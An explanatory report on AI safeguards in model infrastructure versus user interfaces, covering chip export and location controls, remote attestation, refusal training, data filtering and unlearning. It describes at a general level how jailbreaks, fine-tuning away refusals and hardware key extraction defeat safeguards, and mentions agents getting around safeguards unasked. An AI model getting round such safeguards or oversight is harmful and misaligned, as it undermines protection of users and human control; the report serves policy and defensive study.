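# AI safeguards in the infrastructure and in the user interface: how they work, who controls them and what the law requires

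## What is the difference between safeguards in the infrastructure and safeguards in the interface?

An AI safeguard is any technical or design measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. Companies can build safeguards into the infrastructure or the interface. The infrastructure is everything beneath the product a person uses: the chips, data centres and cloud services on which models run (together known as compute), the training process, the model itself, and the channel through which other software reaches it. Training a model to refuse certain requests is therefore an infrastructure safeguard. The interface is the product itself, which may be an app, website, device feature or plug-in, along with its settings, warnings and labels. An example of an interface safeguard is a notice in a chat window telling users to check the answer with a doctor.

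The distinction matters because people can usually reach the same model in several ways. It may be available in its developer's chat app, in products from hundreds of other companies and, for some models, as a download that people can run on their own computers. A safeguard in one app protects only that app's users. Safeguards in the infrastructure cover more of these routes, but the companies running them often know less about who is asking and why.

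### Basic terms

A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers, set during training, that determine the model's output for a given input. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive its answers.

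Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. A hospital might use it to adapt a model to medical note-taking, but it can also remove behaviour that the developer trained in. A classifier is a separate program that reads requests or answers and flags those that break a rule. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give an answer its safeguards should have blocked.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven degrees of access to a model. The most restricted models can't be used by anyone outside the company. The other degrees are models available only inside a particular application (the report's example is the image generator Midjourney v7), models with an API, models that customers can also fine-tune through the API, and three grades of download. Each additional access route is another place where a safeguard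 may be missing.

### The path of a request

Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks a homework app which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The small company that makes the app has no model of its own and pays a large developer for access to one.

On the phone, the makers of the app and the operating system decide what protection exists. They can offer age settings, parental controls, time limits and a button for reporting bad answers. The app maker may also know the user's age, school year and earlier questions.

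Before the question leaves the app, the app maker's software adds a system prompt to it. *AI governance challenges part 2*, an introduction to the subject from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a system prompt as extra instructions that accompany every request and that the user never sees. The homework company might use it to tell the model to answer at school level and to add first-aid advice whenever a question touches on poisons. The company can also run its own classifier. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, mentions classifiers and end-user monitoring as measures that may suit companies building on someone else's model.

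The combined text then goes to the API, where the model's owner checks the account behind it. Some models are open only to certain customers. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that have passed one of its verification programmes, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. In the example of the homework company, such a check would apply to the company. The fifteen-year-old has no account with the model's owner, and the owner may never learn that a child asked the question.

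The API's owner can also screen the request itself. The Frontier Model Forum lists tools for this, including purpose-built classifiers, general language models instructed to act as judges, and probes that read the model's internal signals. If one of these tools flags the request, the owner can block it, log it for review or shut the system down.

A request that passes reaches the model's weights, where the safeguards come from training. The developer may have removed dangerous material from the training data, rewarded answers that human raters approved of, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Training also affects whose instructions the model follows when they conflict. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gives every instruction an authority level, and its models are supposed to follow the higher one. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026)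 reports that under OpenAI's rules, as revised in October 2026, OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. If the child typed a request that contradicted a rule in the homework company's system prompt, the model would normally follow the company's rule.

The computation runs on chips, which the model's owner often rents from a cloud provider. That provider could in principle verify which processes run on its hardware and for whom. Bengio and colleagues caution that hardware methods cannot monitor for every kind of threat and that some need specialised equipment.

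The API's owner can then screen the answer with another classifier before sending it back. If the answer is an image or a sound file, the owner may embed a watermark, a pattern that identifies the file as AI-generated. Finally, the app maker decides how to display the answer, perhaps with an AI label and a poisons helpline number beside it. Later, the API's owner can look for signs of misuse across many requests and close the account that sent them.

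One company may hold several of these positions. A developer with its own chat app is both the app maker and the API owner, and its users have little reason to notice the difference between the two roles.

### A test for telling the layers apart

A safeguard belongs to the infrastructure layer if it still works when someone reaches the same model by another route, and to the interface layer if it doesn't. For example, a fifteen-year-old who switches from a homework app to a rival product built on the same API loses the first app's age setting, system prompt and helpline number. The model's trained refusals and the API owner's classifiers work as before.

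This change of app shows which layer a safeguard belongs to. For open-weight models, a bigger change, from the API to a downloaded copy, also shows how deep in the infrastructure a safeguard sits. The download includes the model's trained refusals but not the API owner's classifiers, though Bengio and colleagues judge trained refusals much easier to remove from an open-weight model than from a closed one. Controls on chips depend instead on where the model runs, since they apply to everything that runs in a given data centre and nothing that runs elsewhere.

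| Safeguard | Does it act in another app on the same API? | Does it act on a downloaded copy? | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| App maker's system prompt | No | No | Interface |
| Age signal from the operating system | Only if that app receives the signal and uses it | No, unless an app on the device adds it | Interface |
| App store's rules | Only if that app comes from the same store | No, unless the copy runs in an app from the store | Interface |
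| Classifier run by the API's owner | Yes | No | Infrastructure |
| Refusals trained into the weights | Yes | Yes, until someone trains them away | Infrastructure |
| Check by the cloud provider | Yes, if the model runs on the same provider's chips | Only if the copy runs there | Infrastructure |

An app's system prompt is an interface safeguard, even when one company owns the app, the API and the weights. It can look like infrastructure because it passes through the API and the weights process it, but it belongs to a single product. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company puts a system prompt at the start of every conversation in its own web, desktop and mobile apps, and its updates to that prompt do not apply to the Claude API. A business that builds on the API therefore gets the model without those instructions and has to write its own. The model's trained tendency to rank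 a system prompt above a user's wishes is separate from the prompt and is part of the weights. If an API's owner added fixed instructions to every customer's requests, those instructions would count as infrastructure because they would still apply if the app changed.

Whether a filter is an infrastructure safeguard or an interface safeguard depends on where it runs. A classifier that the API's owner applies to all traffic is an infrastructure safeguard, because no app on that API can bypass it. The same classifier would be an interface safeguard if the homework company ran it on its own servers. A filter that the API's owner lets customers switch off falls somewhere between the two, because it protects only the users of customers who leave it on.

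An age signal is a message from a phone's or computer's operating system to an app that gives the user's approximate age. Many apps on the device can receive it, so it reaches further than a setting inside one app. But it prevents nothing until somebody acts on it, and a request sent straight to the API from another machine carries no signal. The app maker might pass the signal to the API's owner, who could then apply a stricter classifier to requests from minors. That classifier would be part of the infrastructure, but it would depend on information that only the interface can supply.

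App store rules are the hardest of the four to classify, because the store is neither the app nor part of the infrastructure beneath it. A store can refuse to distribute an app that lacks, for example, a way to report harmful answers. But the app's developer can usually offer the same model on a website, where the store's rules don't apply. Because the rules cover only one way of delivering an interface, they count as interface safeguards.

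### Other ways of drawing the line

Writers on AI safety divide the field differently and can use the same word to mean different things. The Centre for Future Generations places system prompts and input and output filters in the front-end application, as additions to an already trained model. Under that definition, a filter run by the API's owner would be part of the interface. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts changes to the model itself with "system-level or infrastructure-level protections". Infrastructure there means what surrounds the model, while the definition used here includes the weights. Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox* treats infrastructure more physically, identifying power, computing resources and network access as the points where every AI system must interact with the outside world.

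Bengio and colleagues sort safeguards by time rather than by location: those that developers apply while making the model, those that operate during use, and tools for tracing models and their output afterwards. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, disagrees more sharply. In a post summarised by the Center (2026), he objects that people who talk about "AI safety" treat the technology as a whole system when it is one component of a system. The homework question gives him some support, because whether the answer harms the child depends on both the weights and what the app maker knew and displayed.

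The access-route test is more useful than a division by time or technique for deciding who can enforce a rule, because it shows which people a safeguard does not cover. However, it puts very different things, such as a chip and a trained refusal, in the same category.

### Who gets around a safeguard

Circumvention means getting a result that a safeguard was meant to prevent, either by defeating the safeguard or by using an access route that lacks it. Three parties can do this, each from a different starting position.

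A user of an app can try to get around its safeguards by switching to an app with weaker ones, which requires no technical knowledge, or by using a jailbreak written in ordinary text. The Centre for Future Generations notes that finding a jailbreak requires little technical knowledge.

A business customer of the API has more control than a user of the developer's app. It writes the system prompt, receives the model's answers before any end user does, and can leave out every interface safeguard that the developer built into the app. Where the API's owner permits fine-tuning, the customer can also alter the model's behaviour. The owner's classifiers still apply, however, and the owner can close the customer's account. Neither constraint applies to a person or business that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machine.

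An AI agent is a model equipped with tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs, that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. It may get around a safeguard during a task even though nobody asked it to. Warnings and labels are of little use here because they work by informing a person, and nobody may be watching. Bengio and colleagues describe one response, sandboxing, in which the operator restricts what the agent can affect, for instance by preventing it from posting to the internet or editing files. Sandboxing suits only tasks that the agent can do without acting directly on the world.

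### Where "safety by design" comes from

Safety by design means building protection against foreseeable harm into a product before release, instead of reacting to harm afterwards. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's national online safety regulator, began developing the framework with technology companies in 2018. Julie Inman Grant, the commissioner, compares it to the history of car safety, in which seatbelts went from something campaigners demanded to standard equipment.

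eSafety Commissioner's *Safety by Design* sets out three principles. Service provider responsibility means that the burden of safety should never rest on the user alone: companies should name the people accountable for it, assess risks in advance and engineer out likely misuse. Under user empowerment and autonomy, companies should give people tools to manage their own safety and set the defaults to the most protective level. Transparency and accountability includes publishing figures on abuse and on how well the company's measures work. The principles cover online services in general, and many of the practical steps concern things a user can see, such as reporting buttons, default settings and community rules.

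All this assumes that a company can foresee the harm. Howell (2026), in a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, questions whether safety by design is ever feasible in an uncertain world. This doubt is especially strong for general-purpose models. A developer can try to remove a plainly dangerous ability, but as the Centre for Future Generations points out, generic skills such as writing text become harmful only when someone uses them to do harm.

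The best-known application to generative AI therefore began with one well-defined harm. In July 2023, Thorn and All Tech Is Human convened a working group of AI companies, according to their *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*. Thorn is a child-protection nonprofit that makes software for detecting abuse material, and All Tech Is Human brings together people working on responsible technology. The public commitments followed on 23 April 2024. Thorn (2024) named nine companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On the same day, Polgar (2024) also included Amazon in *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*. Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn told Marketplace that the eSafety team had established the framework and that the new project added detail specific to generative AI.

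Thorn and All Tech Is Human's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) includes safeguards in the infrastructure and groups its measures into development, deployment and maintenance. During development, companies should remove child sexual abuse material from training data. Developers of open-source image, video and audio models should also try to keep depictions of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, because a model can combine the two to generate abuse material. Companies should test models for this misuse before deployment and give users a way to report abuse afterwards. Maintenance includes taking down models built to produce such material and removing them from search results.

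Later work has kept this wide scope. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year, singled out model-hosting sites and search engines as places where companies were missing chances to prevent harm. A protocol that Thorn (2025) wrote with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, covers stages from model training to content moderation. The 2024 paper did leave out companies at both ends of the request's path, the app stores and the providers of rented chips, in order to concentrate on the organisations with the most opportunity for large-scale effect "at this moment". It encouraged readers to extend the approach to the rest.

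## What can chips and cloud providers enforce?

Chip makers and cloud providers can enforce rules about who uses large amounts of compute and where, but rarely rules about what people ask a model. A company that sells chips knows who bought them and can sometimes find out where they are. A cloud provider also knows which customer is paying, how many chips they use and for how long. Those figures are often enough to distinguish a customer training a large model from one hosting a website.

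A chip's computations reveal almost nothing about the content of a request. When a homework app sends a child's question to a model, the chips do the same kind of arithmetic whether the question is about cleaning products or volcanoes. A cloud provider could in principle read what passes through a rented machine, but its customers expect privacy and may encrypt their data. Some cloud providers also run models for customers and can screen requests, but then they are acting as the API's owner.

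Compute controls are therefore suited to preventing harms that require many chips, such as an embargoed company training an advanced model or somebody running thousands of copies of a stolen one. They do little to prevent harms that need only one answer from a model, such as a scam email or bad medical advice.

### Export licences and identity checks

Much of the law at this layer is American, because US companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the terms in January. Under the new terms, shipments of any given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what goes to US customers for use in the US. The buyer must also check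 its own customers' identities, to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the US government still allows Nvidia's H200 chip into China case by case, although Nvidia has stopped selling it there. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, would ban sales of the next generation, Blackwell, for at least 18 months. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking chair Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed, but none of the three bills was law at that point.

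Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid the licence requirement by renting chips in a third country. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows that exception. A company now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will supply significant compute to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such a customer also needs a licence.

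Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", at one data centre or across several linked ones. This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s.

Identity checks on cloud customers are therefore in force, at least for the data centres that this rule covers. Operators must find out who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Operators already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). The article also relays a report that Nvidia now asks neoclouds, cloud firms that buy its chips and rent them out, for customer lists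 before allocating chips to them. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a much broader check, which would require US cloud providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers.

The November rule has some weak points. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that ranks products in an online shop. Recommenders and language models can run on the same chips, so an operator may have to rely on the customer to say which one the customer is running. A customer could also avoid the limit by renting less than that amount from each of several unconnected data centres. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but well for running many copies of a finished one.

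The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. US-owned companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. The rule also formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced. This removes the separate export classification for model weights.

### Thresholds of training computation

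A training threshold is a rule that applies once a developer has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train a model. The usual estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. For every token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six.

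*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes two training-compute thresholds already in use in the European Union. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can generate language, or images or video from text. The models in this table are invented but have realistic sizes.

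| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | No | No |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | Yes | No |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

A cloud provider can make a separate estimate without seeing the model, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours of use. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, the 760 H100s that the US rental rule allows would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second and reach 10^25 operations in a little over a year. This method works only if one provider hosts the whole run. A developer that owns its chips, or spreads the work across several clouds, has to report the total itself.

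The main objection to thresholds is that as training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold becomes less effective each year. Gomes points to DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 while under severe chip restrictions. The company claimed performance close to that of the leading closed models at a fraction of the cost.

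Fine-tuning takes very little compute compared with the thresholds. Gomes cites experiments in which ten training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, were enough to compromise a model's safety training. If each example contained 1,000 tokens, one pass through them with a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 4 × 10^15 operations, less than one two-billionth of the higher EU threshold.

Lawmakers can lower a threshold, but the rule then covers small models too. As the table shows, at 10^23 it already covers an 8-billion-parameter model that fits on a laptop. Thresholds are easier to defend as a simple way to choose which developers to examine, because the amount of training compute is known before anyone has tested the model and frontier developers still use far more of it than the rest.

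### Checking location by signal delay

A server in a known place can check a chip's location by timing the chip's reply to a message. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go out and back, so a chip that replies after *t* milliseconds is at most 150 × *t* kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed, so the practical limit is nearer 100 × *t* kilometres.

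If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away, and probably within 500. It can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because even light in a vacuum would need 17 milliseconds for the round trip. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because a busy network can also cause delay. The test also depends on the reply coming from the right chip, so the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware.

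Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and judges location from server data and signal delay. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it. Nvidia gave no start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That distance corresponds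 to a timing error of a third of a millisecond in fibre, and is easily accurate enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen.

US law does not yet require any of this. The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills attached to the defence bill, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The version a House committee approved in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year to do so. Signal-delay checks are one option. An earlier text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also lists periodic on-site audits, certification by a US-headquartered company that all its chips are accounted for, and other mechanisms the Secretary of Commerce may choose.

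Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, so owners could move chips before the inspectors arrive. The objection is sound and matters most if Commerce chooses audits over signal checks.

The industry has given mixed accounts of whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later makes Foster's account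 easier to believe, at least for software-based tracking.

### Smuggling and remote disabling

Location checks matter because smugglers already move chips in large quantities. Gomes describes a smuggling ring that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million of Nvidia chips over about eight months, ending in May 2025. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, seven times the limit in the rental rule. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a news article from June 2026, reports that the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

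A smuggler can keep a chip offline so that it sends no reply, but the authorities would then know which buyer to ask about it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that location checks would let officials approve more exports because they could focus their limited staff on suspicious cases. Some companies also support the bill, but other industry groups fear that foreign customers will buy elsewhere if their chips send location data back to America.

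Even a perfect location check only detects smuggled chips and doesn't disable them. It also misses a chip that is legally in Malaysia but serves a customer in Beijing, so checks on customers matter too.

Some proposals would go further and let someone switch off a smuggled chip remotely. Nvidia opposes this. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that the owner couldn't control and that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. Hospitals, banks and power companies may all depend on the same model of chip, so one stolen key could shut down many of them at once.

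Supporters of tracking can reply that a location check doesn't need a kill switch, and that none of the mechanisms named in the 2025 draft would stop a chip from working. That reply works for tracking, but it doesn't answer Nvidia's argument against remote disabling, which is still a proposal.

### Remote attestation and confidential computing

Remote attestation lets a machine prove over a network which software it is running. The hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Someone elsewhere can then check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of an approved program. Confidential computing also keeps the model's weights and users' requests encrypted in ordinary memory. The processor decrypts them only inside a protected area that the data centre's operator cannot read.

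Both are commercially available but not yet standard practice. Nvidia has offered confidential computing on its AI chips since the H100. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked the adoption of confidential computing fourth in importance among priorities for AI security. The aim there is to protect the weights from theft. A thief who has copied the weights can run them without the API owner's safeguards, which explains the high rank.

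Confidential computing makes a cloud provider even less able to see what its customers are doing. Attestation can partly make up for this loss of visibility. For example, a developer could prove that its machines load the weights only together with an approved classifier, without showing anyone the requests. Gomes discusses FlexHEG, a more ambitious scheme that is still only a proposal, in which chips would verify compliance with agreed rules. Such hardware might log training runs and limit the computing power available to software whose identity it has not verified.

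Physical tampering is a serious problem for all of these methods. In October 2025, academic researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract attestation keys from server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000, and showed that this also undermined the protection on Nvidia's chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine. It is therefore less of a threat to a developer renting from a cloud provider with guarded buildings than to a government that wants to verify chips in a rival's data centre, where the owner can spend months on a single machine. Tamper-evident seals and surprise inspections would help the government, but they would again require people on site.

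### Hardware that releases only answers

A more drastic idea is to keep the weights in a sealed device. The device would take in requests and return answers without releasing the weights, and it would erase its keys if anyone opened it. Gekker and colleagues call this a "tamper-proof secure weight module", and their experts ranked its development eighth in importance. Nobody has yet deployed one for a frontier model.

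Limiting a device's output would make the theft of a model's weights slow enough to notice, because the weights are far larger than the model's answers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, while a 500-word answer takes up about 3 kilobytes. Even if an attacker inside the company could fill every answer with pieces of the weights, copying the whole model would take more than 300 million answers.

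The module would protect the weights, but unless it also contained a classifier, it would process harmful requests the same way as harmless ones. Engineers would also have to repair and update it without creating a way to extract its contents. The module would have to match the speed of new chips, because a developer is unlikely to accept hardware that makes its best model much slower.

### Models that need no data centre

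None of these mechanisms has much effect on a model that runs on a personal computer, where no cloud provider sees what happens. An 8-billion-parameter model, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Gomes notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, and that by 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models.

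Training such a model requires a data centre. A laptop performing ten trillion operations a second would need more than 2,000 years to train the 8-billion-parameter model in the table. Governments can therefore still impose conditions on the developer before release. A person with one laptop also can't run the thousands of copies that a large automated fraud or hacking campaign might use.

Gomes argues that restricting access to models pushes people towards unmonitored ones, and that governments should put controls into the hardware and allow wide distribution of the weights. He supports the first claim better than the second, because the computers people already use to run small models contain no such controls, and their owners have little reason to replace them with computers that do.

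## What can be trained into a model, and does it survive when the weights are copied?

A model running on a private laptop may have no safeguards except those its developer trained into the weights. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, or make it unable to help by keeping the relevant knowledge out of it. Every copy of the weights includes both kinds of protection, but anyone who has a copy can train the refusals away within minutes and, with more effort, put the missing knowledge back. In experiments so far, the computing needed to do that has cost less than $100.

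A model trained to refuse questions about poisonous gases still contains the chemistry, and a jailbreak can bring it out. No jailbreak can do that if the model never learned the chemistry, but such a model also can't tell the fifteen-year-old with the homework app which cleaning products to keep apart. Removal therefore suits knowledge that few people need and that could cause enormous harm, and much of the research has concentrated on biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

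Removing knowledge from a model does little to change its propensities. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two, giving toxic language and a readiness to comply with harmful requests as examples of propensities. Two other research teams had filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it, and that abusive behaviour doesn't require rare facts. Precise scientific knowledge, by contrast, comes from a small share of documents, which a developer can remove.

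### Training a model to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, a step called pretraining. At this stage it will continue a recipe or a threatening letter equally well.

Safety training comes afterwards. The developer gives the model examples of requests paired with good answers, some of which are refusals, and adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. The model then writes its own answers, human raters or another model score them, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. After enough rounds, the model also refuses many harmful requests that did not appear in the examples.

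This training leaves most of what the model learned earlier in place. O'Brien and colleagues quote an older study that describes the usual result of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" over capabilities that remain. A little more fine-tuning can remove the wrapper. According to Gomes, the UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples were enough to do this within minutes.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much difference the refusals make in two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. With their safeguards intact, the Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests about biological weapons. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95 per cent but barely changed the models' knowledge of the subject.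 One method of removing them took only 51 training examples.

The toolkit combines knowledge and willingness into one score:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy here means the share of correct answers to harmless multiple-choice questions on related biology. It rose from about 55 per cent for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters to about 85 per cent for the one with 405 billion. If both complied with 95 per cent of dangerous requests after losing their safeguards, multiplying accuracy by compliance would give the small model a score of 0.52 and the large one 0.81. If safeguards held compliance to 5 per cent, the scores would be 0.03 and 0.04. The gap between guarded and unguarded models therefore widens with size, but a developer that tests only the guarded version it releases will see almost no change.

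The score is a rough proxy. Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent accuracy, so the formula overstates what small models know. The largest Llama model is 60 percentage points above chance and the smallest 30. The formula also rests on the assumption that a model would answer dangerous questions as well as it answers harmless ones, which Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. Removing the safeguards by fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less. Another removal method caused almost no loss.

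Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its refusals, according to earlier experiments that Dombrowski and colleagues cite. A hospital that adapts a model to medical note-taking should therefore test the refusals again before giving the model to staff.

### Keeping knowledge out, or taking it out

The simplest way to keep a model from learning a subject is to filter the pretraining data. Software searches the documents for words associated with the subject, a classifier may then check the flagged documents, and the developer deletes those that cover it. But an article about farming may contain only one paragraph about a disease, and deleting the whole article loses the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) replaced only the unwanted tokens with a blank marker. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous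 knowledge because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring.

Filtering depends on correct labels, and labels are expensive. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents only by also flagging many harmless ones, which made up more than half of what it flagged. Their alternative confines the unwanted knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can remove:

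1. Before training, the developer reserves a small share of the network's parameters for the unwanted subject.
2. When the model trains on a text about that subject, only the reserved parameters change.
3. When it trains on a text known to be harmless, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
4. When nobody is sure about a text, the whole network trains on it normally.
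5. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

This method tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled texts on the subject mostly change that part too, so the knowledge still collects where the developer can delete it. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology this way. It retained less of that knowledge than models of the same general ability trained on filtered data. The method needed about 6 per cent more computing to reach a given level of general knowledge.

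The developer can also keep both versions, as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) notes. It could offer the full model to trusted users and the reduced one to everybody else. A related method targets behaviour instead of knowledge. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes attaching small modules to finished models of up to 32 billion parameters, so that unintended behaviour from later training collects in a module that the developer can remove. In the largest model, the modules were about 0.4 per cent of its size.

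Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge after pretraining. A common method, representation misdirection, fine-tunes the model so that its internal signals move towards a random pattern for texts on the unwanted subject and stay as they were for other texts. Circuit breaking works similarly, by making the signals for harmful text as unlike the original ones as possible. Both can produce a model that does badly on tests of the unwanted subject. But O'Brien and colleagues found in the earlier literature that several hundred fine-tuning steps (adjustments of the weights), or fewer, could consistently undo such methods.

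Other methods prepare a model for tampering. In latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the model's internal signals to bring out unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, intervened earlier, during pretraining. They filtered medical documents out of the training data but kept some aside. After every 50 normal training steps, they took one step that made the model slightly worse at predicting those documents.

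### What Deep Ignorance found

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, and tested for this knowledge with harmless questions on neighbouring subjects.

To build the filter, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 relevant papers. Software then flagged every training document that contained two or more of those terms. The stricter version of the filter deleted all flagged documents, which made up 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of those in a final stage of higher-quality text. A milder version sent the flagged documents in the final stage to a classifier and deleted 4.96 per cent of that stage's documents. The whole process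 took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

The filtered models scored as well as unfiltered ones on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology, and they suppressed the unwanted knowledge about as well as circuit breaking did. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent right on the standard multiple-choice test of that knowledge, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that showed no list of options, on which the filtered models did no better than chance.

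The advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers tried to train the knowledge back in. Models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what earlier methods had. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not bring the knowledge back in these models.

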